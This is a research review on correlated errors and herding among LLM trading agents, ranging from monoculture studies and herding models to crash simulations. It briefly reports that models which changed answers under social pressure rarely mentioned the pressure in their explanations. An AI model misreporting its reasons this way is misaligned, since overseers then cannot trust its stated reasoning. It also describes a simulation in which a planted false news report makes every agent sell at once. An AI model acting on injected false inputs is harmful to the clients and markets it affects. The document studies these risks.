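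They attribute much of the correlation to preference training, in which developers train a model on pairs of answers so that it becomes more likely to give the preferred one. In the model Tulu 3, this step raised the error correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 for the 8-billion-parameter version and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the 70-billion one. Accuracy also rose, by about 2 points for the smaller version and 10 for the larger. A third comparison showed an even larger increase in correlation, but its starting model was barely better than chance, and random guessing produces nearly uncorrelated errors.

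This is good evidence that preference training raises correlation, but preference training cannot be the only cause, because a version of Llama without it already had a correlation of 0.36. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, so shared errors may be more likely than they would be in trading. Unrelated forecasters also tend to fail on the same hard questions, which raises error correlation.

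### Agents that stay alike when paid to differ

Algorithmic monoculture is the reliance of many decision-makers on one algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that it can lower the overall quality of decisions even if the shared algorithm is more accurate for each user than the alternatives, and even without an unexpected shock. Each firm can therefore have good reason to adopt the most accurate model even though the group would do better with a variety of less accurate ones.

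*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) generalizes the model and proves that the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one self-interested users reach, so the loss may be limited. Both papers study settings such as hiring, where firms choose among candidates. Their models have no price that falls as everyone sells, so this bound does not apply to a market crash.

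Traders often gain by avoiding what everyone else is doing, so it matters whether copies of a model can act differently when that is rewarded. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 LLMs and 301 people to name things such as a city, a color or a letter. Some only had to give a valid answer, some had to match an unseen partner, and some had to give a different answer from their partner. The table shows how often two participants gave the same answer.

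| Task | Two people | Two copies of one LLM | Two different LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

The LLMs did respond to the goal. Their written reasoning in the last task was mostly about choosing something obscure, but copies that reason alike often find the same obscure answer. Copies of reasoning models managed to differ more often than copies of other models. Gemma 3 27B hardly adjusted, and its copies still matched 93% of the time when they were supposed to differ.

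When Ballestero and colleagues told the models to list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, copies matched only 12% of the time. The models could therefore produce enough different answers, but did not spread their choices over them unprompted. Similarly, an LLM trader looking for an uncrowded stock could pick the same "overlooked" company as every other copy. If the only choices are buying and selling, two agents will be on the same side half the time even if they randomize perfectly.

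### Whether another provider helps

Researchers disagree about whether using several providers makes agents more independent, partly because they make different comparisons. Some compare copies of one model with a mixture of models. In all three studies that report figures for both, the agents in the mixture are less alike. The correlation falls from 0.91 to 0.59 in Fortuna and Bertalanič's estimates and from 0.68 to 0.40 in Begin and colleagues' tests, and the rate of matching answers falls from 58% to 37% in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment.

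Other studies compare models from the same company with models from different companies, and the difference in agreement is small. The largest, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Coming from the same company raised the rate by about 2 percentage points there and 7 on the larger leaderboard. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers accounted for company. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, 2025) likewise found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

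Kim and colleagues had about 60,000 pairs on the larger leaderboard, so they could detect an effect that a study of 21 pairs would easily miss. The lack of a significant company effect in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* therefore doesn't rule out a small one. Smaller studies have had mixed results. In a fact-checking test, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma and a Qwen model had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) found that agents from the same model family often succeeded and failed together more than other agents did.

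Models from different companies can have highly correlated errors without reasoning alike. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against 0.1–0.3 in earlier work on human forecasters. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, so the models' errors on each question all include the same outcome. Forecasters who knew nothing and answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. The 0.77 correlation shows that combining these models would improve the forecasts very little, but it overstates how similar the forecasts are.

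Trading signals give a more direct comparison. *Quant-Arena* (2026) had models develop strategies that rank stocks, and the rankings of nine models had an average correlation of 0.47. In each of the three most similar pairs, the models came from different developers. Claude Opus and DeepSeek were the closest, at 0.94. Yet two models' top 75 stocks had only about nine in common on average, an overlap of 6%. Opus and DeepSeek had about 39 in common, an overlap of 36%. Models with broadly similar views may therefore buy quite different stocks, and a market with a single asset cannot show this.

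The company that made a model is thus a poor guide to how independent the model will be. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better guide by compressing two models' texts together to measure how much they have in common. Among pairs of 38 models, those with the least similar texts had about half as many shared failures in excess of chance as those with the most similar texts. However, the relationship was weak for individual pairs.

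Similarity also depends on the task. In *The Interaction Tax* (2026), the correlation between the scores of Claude, GPT and Gemini ranged from −0.45 on a molecule-design problem to 0.50 on a route-planning problem. A firm that wants independent agents should therefore measure the correlation of their orders on the data they will trade on.

Even different models make errors that are far from independent. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) combined three models to decide how prediction markets had turned out. This raised accuracy by 1 percentage point, compared with the roughly 9 points expected if their errors had been independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

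In Fortuna and Bertalanič's test, mixing five similarly accurate models reduced the error by 6.6% compared with groups that used only one of them. No mixture beat the most accurate model, so a forecaster should use that model alone. A regulator worried about simultaneous selling might still prefer a mixture, because a less accurate model that sells on a different day makes the market less one-sided.

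### Which kinds of variety lower correlation

Personas lower the correlation between agents' errors when they change how an agent approaches a problem. Begin and colleagues gave ten agents different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, and the error correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 without a loss of accuracy. *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026) compared two sets of personas, and the set with more distinct perspectives had 19% lower error correlation. Ballestero and colleagues instead defined personas by age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education. These personas brought LLMs somewhat closer to human variety, but copies of the same model still matched far more often than people did when the goal was to differ.

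Varied instructions have a similar effect. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), votes from twelve prompts that each checked a different aspect of a proof were less correlated than votes from one prompt repeated twelve times. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave each agent a different method for breaking down an estimate and reduced the error by 4.6%, but the reduction was not significant after they corrected for testing several prompts.

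Raising the temperature lowers the correlation by adding randomness. In Begin and colleagues' test, the correlation fell from 0.85 at a temperature of 0.3 to 0.54 at 1.0, with little change in accuracy. At 1.5 it fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped by about 8 percentage points. Whether this makes a market steadier depends on what the agents decide. When they estimate a quantity, extra randomness scatters their answers but leaves the shared error in place, and Fortuna and Bertalanič found that the average of ten agents improved by about 1% at most. When agents only buy or sell, randomness weakens their shared tendency to choose one side. Doubling the temperature lowers a 90% chance of buying, p, to 75%, which reduces (2p−1)² from 0.64 to 0.25. The agents then act less on their own analysis, even when it is right.

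There is less evidence about the effect of giving agents different data. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) shows mathematically why it should matter. Agents that read the same source share its errors as well as their model's, and neither adding agents nor varying their prompts can remove these shared errors. *One Size Fits None* (2026) tested LLMs that recommend investments to clients with different needs. Web search made each portfolio more diversified, but it also made GPT-5.4 models' portfolios for different clients more alike, apparently because the searches led to the same current products. GPT-4o did not show this effect.

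Changing the base model lowers correlation between agents most consistently, but it may not change the market outcome. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated a freight market in which 50 LLM agents each chose among 20 carriers every day. On the first day, GPT, Claude and Gemini agents all favored the same carrier, although none had seen the others' choices. Dividing the agents among the three models had no clearly detectable effect on how concentrated the market became. Showing agents how much capacity each carrier had left reduced concentration by a third, because it gave them a reason to choose other carriers.

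Another option is to include programs that do not use a language model. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), a proposal for managing institutional investments with LLM agents, recommends combining several base models with conventional optimization programs. The optimization programs would not share an LLM's misreading of a news item, although they could still react similarly to the same prices.

### What this changes in the herding models

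Kirman's model and the Ising-type models both assume that agents' random changes of mind are independent. In Kirman's model, with a spontaneous switching rate of ε = 0.001, about ten of 10,000 agents change sides on their own in each sweep. Suppose instead that all 10,000 are copies of one LLM, and something in their input makes them all change sides together once every 1,000 sweeps on average. An experimenter who watched a single agent would measure the same ε in both cases.

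At the population level, however, independent switches break up a herd, while joint switches move the whole herd to the other side, turning a 90–10 split into 10–90. An input that makes every copy sell can turn a balanced population into a herd in one step. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) studies such joint selling in a simulation of wealth management.

In the Ising-type model with a majority force of β = 1.5, it takes about 2 million sweeps for enough agents in a group of 100 to dissent by chance and reverse the majority. If a shared input pushes every copy to the other side once in 1,000 sweeps, the herd reverses about that often, and a larger population no longer makes it more stable. Bouchaud's random-field version includes public information that affects all agents, but the strict test of herding holds that information constant. With LLM agents, this requires more than removing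 the news, because the date, the price history or the order of the options in the prompt can still change for every copy at once.

Copies that never interact can even reproduce Kirman's distribution exactly. Suppose that each day's prompt gives all copies the same probability p of buying, that p varies between days with density proportional to [p(1−p)]^(α−1), and that each copy then draws independently. The number of buyers has the same distribution as the number of ants at one food source when the Kirman ratio is α, and the pairwise correlation is again 1/(2α+1). A correlation of 0.7 corresponds to a ratio of about 0.21, at which at least 90 of 100 copies would be on the same side about two days in three.

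## Telling imitation from a shared cause

Suppose an experimenter counts how many of 100 LLM traders are buying on each of many separate days, and the counts fit Kirman's stationary distribution perfectly. The traders may have recruited one another, or they may never have had any contact. More days of the same data would not show which happened, so the experimenter has to change what the agents see.

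### Why snapshots are not enough

Statisticians call Kirman's distribution beta-binomial, and *Mean First Passage Time of the Symmetric Noisy Voter Model* (2025) notes that it holds for any finite population. A short calculation confirms that copies which never interact can produce it too. If N copies buy independently with a shared probability p, which varies with density proportional to [p(1−p)]^(α−1), averaging over p gives the chance of exactly k buyers:

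P(k) = C(N,k) · B(α+k, α+N−k) / B(α,α).

Here C(N,k) is the number of ways to choose k agents from N, and B(a,b) is the integral of p^(a−1)(1−p)^(b−1) from 0 to 1. Since B(a+1, b−1)/B(a,b) = a/(b−1),

P(k+1)/P(k) = (N−k)(α+k) / [(k+1)(α+N−k−1)].

Detailed balance gives the same ratio for Kirman's ants, so the two distributions are identical. Knowing which agents bought doesn't help tell the mechanisms apart either, because both treat all agents alike and so make every group of k buyers equally likely.

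The Ising-type model has the same problem. Choices are exchangeable if swapping two agents never changes a probability. By de Finetti's theorem, any infinite exchangeable sequence behaves like independent draws from one common probability that is itself random. The Curie-Weiss model behaves this way at every population size, with or without a shared bias, provided agents don't avoid the majority. This is a known result that Liggett, Steif and Tóth (2007) build on in *Statistical mechanical systems on complete graphs, infinite exchangeability, finite extensions*. In a large population with a majority force of β = 1.5, the equivalent non-interacting agents would buy with probability 93% on half the days and 7% on the other half.

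Even the order of traders' choices may not show whether they copied each other. In Pólya's urn, a person draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely on the next draw, much as traders might copy their predecessors. Yet *The Statistical Compass* (2026) shows that the probability of a sequence depends only on how many balls of each colour it contains, and equals the probability under independent draws that share a single colour probability, itself drawn from a beta distribution. *The infinite extendibility problem for exchangeable real-valued random vectors* (2019) remarks that this equivalence is hard to guess from the urn's rule. A complete record of one run in which each trader acts once may therefore fit copying and a common cause equally well.

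A common random probability always makes the count for identical agents vary at least as much as coin flips with the same average, so if the count varies less, the agents must be avoiding one another's choices. A count that varies exactly as much as coin flips doesn't prove that the agents act independently. In *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), agents sometimes copy and sometimes contradict the others, and when the two tendencies balance, the count varies as it would for independent coin flips.

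*Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski, 1991) describes a related difficulty, which economists call the reflection problem. In a simple version, each agent's expected position is z + bm, where z is the effect of a shared input, m the average position and b the strength of imitation. Averaging over agents gives m = z + bm, so m = z/(1−b). An average position of 0.4 could mean z = 0.4 with no imitation, or z = 0.1 with b = 0.75. The average alone can't distinguish these cases, because it is itself a result of what the agents do.

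Manski also showed that researchers cannot infer whose behaviour people respond to from behaviour alone. He concluded that controlled experiments and people's own explanations must remain important evidence. Experiments are easier to run with LLM agents, but the agents' explanations are less useful than people's. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) found that models that had changed an answer under pressure rarely mentioned the pressure.

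### A weak lean and weak imitation

Imitation and a shared cause can also act together. With a shared bias h, the Ising-type population rests where

m = tanh(βm + h).

(This formula adds h to βm, so h here is β times the h in the formula that De Marzo and colleagues fitted.) Suppose h = 0.1. Without imitation, β is 0 and m is 0.10, a split of 55 to 45. With β = 0.8 and no bias, the population stays balanced, because 0.8 is below the threshold of 1. With both bias and imitation, m is 0.39, a split of about 70 to 30. The bias creates a small majority, and agents enlarge it by following it until the average stops changing.

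Hiding the others' choices would lower m by 0.29, and removing the lean would lower it by 0.39. These reductions add up to more than m itself because the effect of each cause depends on the other, so it makes little sense to attribute a fraction of this majority to imitation.

Imitation can also make a shared cause look stronger than it is. Suppose the lean alternates between +0.1 and −0.1, and each phase lasts long enough for the population to settle. The pairwise correlation between agents' choices is then 0.01 without imitation and 0.15 with β = 0.8. In a very large population, imitation reduces the effective number of agents from about 100 to about 7.

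### Five tests

The table gives the predictions for a population that is one-sided under each explanation. The Ising-type column assumes no shared bias.

| Test | Kirman's model, α below 1 | Ising-type model, β above 1 | Shared cause only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the others' choices | The herd fades over about 1/(2ε) sweeps | The herd disappears within a few sweeps | Nothing changes |
| Show a randomly chosen majority | Switching rises in a straight line with the share on the other side | The response is S-shaped, with a slope above 1 at an even split | No response |
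| Run parallel worlds on identical inputs | Worlds take different sides and reverse at different times | Worlds take different sides and stay there | All worlds take the same side and change together |
| Enlarge the population | One-sidedness fades once N passes about r/ε | One-sidedness stays the same | One-sidedness stays the same |
| Follow reversals while inputs stay constant | Herds last about 1/(2ε) sweeps at any size | The wait for a reversal grows exponentially with N | No reversals |

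Hiding the other agents' choices is the most direct test, but it also removes a repeated word, such as "buy", from the prompt. Hu and Qu asked six small open-weight models a question, inserted six lines that all asserted the same wrong answer, and asked again. The models gave up 79% of their correct answers when the lines were attributed to a panel of experts, 67% when the lines named no speaker, and 57% when they were attributed to numbered people. They gave up 10% when the prompt only asked them to double-check.

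The reason agents respond to the list may not matter to how the market moves. If one agent's purchase adds a "buy" to the next agent's prompt and makes that agent more likely to buy, the herd can grow whether or not the model treats the word as another agent's opinion. But an experimenter who wants to show that agents respond to the others' actual choices should compare these runs with ones where the list stays in the prompt but always shows an even split. In a market, the experimenter also has to control the price, for instance by showing agents prices recorded in another run, so that their own orders cannot affect them.

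**Showing a random majority.** When the experimenter draws the displayed count at random, news and prompt quirks can't explain why answers vary with it. The response curves described earlier come from experiments close to this design. But the curves may depend on the social setting. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) assigned each agent an initial preference for one option and its peers a preference for the other. Four of six models conformed more when names were attached to the choices, and five conformed more when the agents faced an evaluation. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to names but reacted strongly to evaluation. A curve measured with anonymous choices might therefore underestimate imitation among traders whose results appear on a public ranking.

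Changing the mix of models is a less clean test. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) cites studies in which LLMs agreed more often with peers who shared their persona or group. If agents also agree more often with copies of themselves, sharing a model both strengthens imitation and gives them a common bias, so replacing some of the copies changes both.

The song experiment used **parallel worlds**. Agents in different worlds cannot influence each other, so any correlation between their choices must come from a shared cause. If choices are more strongly correlated within worlds than between them, the excess comes from interaction. Manski noted that multiple equilibria can help a researcher identify social effects, since otherwise identical groups may then behave differently.

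Agents may be imitating each other even when every world takes the same side. With β = 0.8 and h = 0.1, for example, every large world settles near 0.39. A bias can also hide a much stronger majority force if all worlds start balanced. De Marzo and colleagues ran 50 Gemma 3 27B agents 25 times from an even split on one political question, and the group always moved to the same side. When 70% of agents started on the other side, some runs ended on each side, and when 90% did, nearly all runs stayed there. Experimenters should therefore start some worlds with a majority on one side and some with a majority on the other.

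**Population size.** Enlarging the population separates Kirman's model from the other two explanations, but not an Ising-type herd from a shared cause. This is why the earlier method of estimating β from the margins of repeated votes fails. *Approximation Techniques for the Reconstruction of the Probability Measure* (Ballesteros, Naumkin and Toth, 2025) gives the average squared margin as about N/(1−β) below the threshold and m²N² above it. If agents that never interact all buy with probability 0.9 on half the days and 0.1 on the others, the squared margin averages about 0.64N². The method would then give an estimate of β = 1.37, although the true value is 0.

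Smaller shared influences can also be mistaken for imitation. Itkin points out that when a shared input fluctuates, a population's swings shrink more slowly as the population grows than sampling noise would, and that such an input can produce a power law without a phase transition. The prompt should also show totals rather than a list of agents like the one De Marzo and colleagues used, which got longer as N grew.

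Election data show how hard it is to tell imitation from a shared cause. *A voter model on networks and multivariate beta distribution* (Mori, Hisakado and Nakayama, 2018) examined ten American presidential elections in 3,105 counties. After national swings were removed, each county's vote share varied around its own average far more than independent voting would allow, and the correlation between neighbouring counties was 0.83. An earlier study of French elections had attributed long-range correlations in turnout to a shared "cultural field", arguing that direct influence could not produce such a narrow distribution. Mori and colleagues showed that a network version of Kirman's model can produce both the correlation and the narrow distribution. Imitation is therefore a possible explanation but not a proven one, because a regional recession would also move neighbouring counties together.

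**Reversals.** A shared cause can reverse every world in the same sweep, while recruitment converts agents one at a time. If worlds reverse at different times under constant inputs, that is strong evidence of interaction. The run has to be longer than the memory time of 1/(2ε) sweeps that Moran and colleagues derived in order to contain reversals. The experimenter also has to keep the model version fixed, because a provider update could reverse all the worlds at once.

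### What trading records can show

Researchers who study real markets usually have only records of trades. Their most common tool is the measure that Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny proposed in 1992, known as LSV. Bikhchandani and Sharma give it as

H(i,t) = |p(i,t) − p(t)| − AF(i,t),

where p(i,t) is the share of buyers among the funds that traded stock i in quarter t, and p(t) is the average of that share over all stocks. AF is the gap that chance alone would produce. If p(t) is 50% and 60 of the 100 funds trading a stock are buyers, the gap is 10%, chance accounts for 4%, and H is 6%.

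Average values for human fund managers are small: studies of American funds found 2.7% for pension funds in 1985–89, 2.5% for mutual funds in 1974–84 and 3.4% for a larger set of mutual funds in 1975–94. If the number of buyers follows a beta-binomial distribution, a value of 2.5% among 100 funds corresponds to a pairwise correlation of about 0.02. Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.4 between the errors of different LLMs. If their trades were equally correlated, the value would be about 24%.

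LSV measures correlated trading and cannot identify its cause. Because recruitment and a common random probability can produce the same distribution of buyers, they can also produce the same value of H. The measure has other weaknesses:

- It depends on how many funds trade. With a correlation of 0.1 and a beta-binomial count, H averages about 5% for 10 funds, 9.5% for 100 and 13% for a very large number. *Measuring herding intensity* gives a formal explanation of the bias and places the true value between LSV and a correction that other researchers proposed.
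- It misses market-wide moves. If every agent sold every stock on the same day, p(i,t) and p(t) would both be zero, and so would H.
- It counts traders and ignores the size of their trades. It also cannot tell whether the same funds keep herding from one quarter to the next.

Other measures of herding have their own problems. Wermers measured whether the weights of stocks in different funds' portfolios change together. But when a stock's price rises, its weight tends to increase in every portfolio that holds it, even if nobody trades. Christie and Huang tested whether stocks' returns cluster more closely around the market return during large price moves. They found that returns were more spread out and took this as evidence against herding, but Bikhchandani and Sharma note that the test misses herds that move the whole market in one direction.

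Later returns are not enough to distinguish imitation from a shared cause either. Wermers found that stocks herds bought outperformed stocks they sold over the next six months, and argued that herding may help prices absorb information. If prices had reversed instead, imitation could explain the reversal, but so could copies of one model making the same mistake.

For LLM agents, prompt logs would be more informative than any of these measures. They would show whether an agent had seen other agents' trades, or a price those trades had moved, before it decided. If it had seen neither, it could not have been imitating them. The remedy also depends on the cause, because delaying the publication of trades can weaken imitation but does not reduce a bias shared by all copies of a model.

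### An experiment for LLM traders

A decisive experiment could use two assets with the same prospects and equal, fixed prices. Each agent holds one asset and, on its turn, either keeps it or switches to the other at no cost. The prompt gives the agent's own holding and the number of other agents holding each asset. It contains no news, and everything else in it, including the date, is the same in every world.

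The experimenter would first question agents one at a time under randomly chosen majorities and record how often they leave each asset. Suppose a straight line fits these rates, with ε = 0.01 and r = 0.5. In Kirman's model, herding then fades above 51 agents. A group of 20 would be a poor choice because it would be one-sided under both Kirman's model and a strong majority force. With 200 agents the Kirman ratio is about 4, so the two theories' predictions clearly differ.

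The memory time, 1/(2ε), is 50 sweeps. In Kirman's model, only 5% of a starting imbalance would remain after three memory times, so each world would run for 150 sweeps, or 30,000 decisions. The experimenter would show agents the real counts in 20 worlds, with every agent starting on asset A in ten of them and on asset B in the other ten. In another 20 worlds, agents would always see an even split. The total is 1.2 million decisions.

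The table shows the approximate average position after 150 sweeps, with holders of A counted as +1. The last row has a larger bias, chosen to produce the same majority as the row above it.

| Explanation | Real counts, started on A / on B | Standard deviation between worlds with the same start | Even split shown, started on A / on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirman, ε = 0.01, r = 0.5 | +0.05 / −0.05 | 0.34 | 0 / 0 |
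| Ising-type, β = 1.5, no bias | +0.86 / −0.86 | 0.05 | 0 / 0 |
| Weak imitation and weak lean, β = 0.8, h = 0.1 | +0.4 / +0.4 | 0.11 | +0.1 / +0.1 |
| Shared bias only, h = 0.41 | +0.4 / +0.4 | 0.07 | +0.4 / +0.4 |

A lasting difference between the two starting points would indicate a majority force above the threshold. Recruitment would instead produce a wide spread between worlds, about five times the spread for independent agents. The last two explanations differ only in the worlds that always show an even split, but the gap there is 0.3, or about ten standard errors with 20 worlds of each kind.

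The number of decisions needed depends mainly on how often agents switch by themselves. Running a world with four times the critical population for three memory times takes about 6r/ε² decisions. If ε were 0.001 instead of 0.01, each world would need 2,000 agents, 1,500 sweeps and 3 million decisions. At that scale, it would be cheaper to measure single agents' responses thoroughly and simulate the population from them, as Flint and colleagues did for naming games. Only a few worlds would then need to be run with real LLMs, as a check.

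## Deployed trading agents and crash simulations

The evidence about LLM agents that already trade customers' money consists of a few adoption figures and statements by traders and officials. Nobody can restart these agents from an even split, show them a false count or hide the other agents from them, as experimenters can with LLM traders in a study. Researchers have also run simulations to estimate what larger numbers of agents would do in a crash.

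### How much LLM agents trade

Wang and Saxena note in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) that the American retail broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026. This is the largest reported figure. They name Composer and RockAlpha as other products through which LLM agents manage real money. Private investors can also build their own agents from published code. The most widely used academic design has over 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, but a star is only a bookmark and doesn't mean that anyone trades with the program.

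Many more people ask AI for advice than let it trade for them. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* cites a March 2026 survey of 938 American investors in which 62% used AI tools for investment decisions and 22% used them to help with portfolio decisions. Most of these tools would not count as trading agents here, because the investor still places the order.

Professional desks seem to be more cautious. In November 2026, St. Clair reported in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that traders expected to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Alexander and Xiao argue in *An agentic bank?* (2026) that claims that banks have adopted AI also deserve scepticism, because adoption has no clear definition and its returns are hard to measure.

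How far the accounts' orders can move a price depends on how much money they hold, how often they trade and whether they trade the same shares. The number of accounts alone does not determine it. Orders from Robinhood's accounts could move the price of a small, thinly traded stock a great deal and hardly move the prices of the largest stocks.

Kirman and Ising models make different predictions for a population of 150,000 accounts. In Kirman's model with a recruitment probability of 0.5, the population would usually be one-sided only if each account changed sides on its own less than once in 300,000 turns. That is implausible for agents that sample their answers. In an Ising model with a majority force above 1, a population this large could still herd.

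### Whether deployed agents have herded

There appears to be no documented case of deployed LLM agents imitating one another. Officials and researchers write about what such agents could do. OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, likewise describes the harm as plausible.

Nof1's public contests cannot show whether deployed LLM trading agents herd. If the eight traders in Alpha Arena chose sides by flipping coins, six or more would still be on the same side 29% of the time. The contestants also ran on different models, while thousands of accounts at one broker may share a few models.

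Low volatility is weak evidence that agents act independently. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, a simulation study by the independent researcher Saurabh Kohli, found that agents made the market's worst weeks considerably worse but hardly changed its overall volatility, so a supervisor who watched only overall volatility would have missed their effect.

Order records would reveal more. If 150,000 accounts independently bought or sold at random, their average position would have a standard deviation of less than 0.003, so even a small excess would stand out. But the accounts may be spread across many platforms, and platforms have reasons not to share clients' data. Kohli proposes secure aggregation, which lets a supervisor learn the total of all platforms' orders without seeing any one platform's figure. The platforms would also add a little random noise to protect individual clients.

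Such totals would reveal the average correlation between agents but not its cause, for which a supervisor would also need the agents' prompt logs.

### The precedent of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several percent within minutes and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. Wang and Saxena put the temporary loss at nearly one trillion dollars. The crash did not involve language models, but it shows how trading programs can amplify a fall that they did not all start.

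American regulators concluded that an investment firm's program had begun to sell 75,000 stock-index futures. The program based its pace on trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought some of the futures and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Futures prices stopped falling after the exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds.

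The program would have sold even if every other trader had been buying. But other traders' activity changed how fast it sold, and its sales changed what they did next. LLM agents that react to prices can form the same kind of feedback loop.

### Four hundred agents in a falling market

Wang and Saxena estimated how much LLM agents could deepen a market crash. They first measured how three recent models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash) traded a single position, then put hundreds of agents that made the same decisions into a simulated market. In the simulation, 400 agents using a model that sells when prices fall deepened a crash the size of the one in 2010 from 9.2% to 17.3%.

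The feedback can be roughly estimated by assuming that each 1% fall in the price makes the agents sell enough to push it down a further g%. The total fall is then the original fall divided by 1 − g. For a 9.2% fall to become 17.3%, g must be about 0.47. Because g is below 1, the agents enlarge a fall that something else started but could not sustain one by themselves.

If g rose in proportion to the number of agents, it would reach 1 at about 850 agents, and any small fall would then grow. This estimate is rough because an agent that has sold everything cannot sell again, and buyers may return once a share looks cheap.

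Wang and Saxena also gave all agents the same false news report, and the simulated market crashed in every run with 400 agents. Each agent sold its whole position in one order, and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle, so the agents did not need to react to one another to cause the crash. The false report was a shared cause, whereas the deeper 2010-sized crash involved indirect imitation through the price.

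These results assume that the agents all trade the same stock and that their responses stay as Wang and Saxena measured them. Agents that sold in stages, or at different times, would give buyers longer to respond. The number 400 is also meaningful only relative to the depth of the simulated market, so it is not directly comparable to Robinhood's 150,000 accounts.

### Shared views and shared risk rules

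Kohli studied agents that each manage a client's savings across 20 stocks and cash. He drew the stocks' underlying returns from 33 years of real data and let the agents' orders move prices. Each agent forms a view of every stock and adjusts its client's portfolio. A separate program then checks the portfolio's risk every day and may order sales.

The agents' views are highly correlated. In the model, 40% of the variance in a view is specific to the client. Of the rest, 48% is common to all AI models and 52% is specific to the provider. The chance that two agents use the same provider is 0.66, a figure that Kohli took from worldwide chatbot use, where one provider had 80.5% of the market in September 2026. The average correlation between two agents' views is therefore

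0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) ≈ 0.49,

which makes the effective number of agents about 2.0, however many clients there are. Chatbot use is a loose guide to which models wealth managers would choose. With the less concentrated market shares among business customers, the number is 2.7, and even if no two agents shared a provider it would be only 3.5.

In Kohli's simulation, market-wide selling did not increase when more agents used the same provider. Because the agents shared views, they mostly moved money from some stocks to others. They crowded into the same stocks, but the total amount invested in shares stayed much the same.

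The risk rules caused the selling. Some agents follow a volatility target, which cuts a client's holdings when prices become more turbulent. A client with 60% in shares has a volatility target of 12%. If the portfolio's estimated volatility doubles to 24%, the rule cuts the shares from 60% to 30%. Other agents follow a drawdown rule, which halves a client's holdings after a loss of more than 15%.

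The volatility rule makes the agents of cautious and adventurous clients start selling at about the same time. A client with 90% in stocks has a volatility target of 18%, and one with 30% has a target of 6%. A portfolio's volatility is roughly proportional to the fraction held in stocks, so both clients reach their targets when stock market volatility is about 20%. Rebalancing thresholds cause small differences in when their agents start to sell. The sales can raise volatility further and trigger more selling.

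Kohli measured how far the agents' orders moved the whole market over five days, and took the fall that was exceeded only 1% of the time. This fall was 1.47–1.90 times as large as the one caused by a traditional robo-adviser, an automated service that had identical views but reviewed each client only once every 21 trading days. In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents that held 10% of the market would have deepened the market's fall by about 8.6 percentage points.

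Kohli then tested several remedies. Spreading agents across more providers changed the worst five-day fall by only 0.2%. Three measures combined reduced it by 63%, at no measurable cost to clients. They were different risk-rule settings for different clients, spreading each sale over several days, and a circuit breaker on the agents' participation in trading. Varied settings worked best against volatility targets, and slower selling worked best against drawdown cuts.

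Kohli's finding that shared views are fairly harmless depends on how little those views can change a portfolio. Kohli set the agents' adjustments so that a client's returns would typically deviate by only 0.8% from those of the long-term plan, which means a pessimistic agent cannot sell everything. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, agents can sell everything, and the market crashes when they share a reason to sell.

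| | Wang and Saxena | Kohli |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI decides | Whether to sell a position in one stock | Small shifts among 20 stocks |
| What makes agents sell together | The model's reaction to news or falling prices | Fixed risk rules that react to volatility and losses |
| Main result | A 9.2% crash becomes 17.3% | The worst five-day falls are 1.47–1.90 times as large as with monthly reviews |
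| What reduces the selling | Automatic halts and loss limits outside the model | Varied risk rules, slower selling and a participation limit |

The comparison with robo-advisers also measures the effect of speed more than the effect of language models. The main differences are that the AI agents check risk every day, trade faster and become more active after large price moves, all of which an ordinary program could do. Kohli cites the precedent of "portfolio insurance", a set of formulas for selling shares as prices fell, which covered $60–90 billion in shares in October 1987.

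Kohli also found that doubling the agents' share of the market made the worst falls about 39% larger. This follows largely from his assumption that price moves grow with the square root of net orders, so that doubling net orders moves the price 41% more. If prices moved in direct proportion to orders, as in some of the herding models above, adding agents would increase the falls by more.

### Trading halts and loss limits

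American exchanges pause trading in a stock when its price moves too far too fast. Under this rule, called Limit Up-Limit Down, the price of a large stock must stay at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds before a pause begins. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, none of the 300 runs with false news triggered a pause. A fall that ended or reversed within seconds would not trigger this kind of rule.

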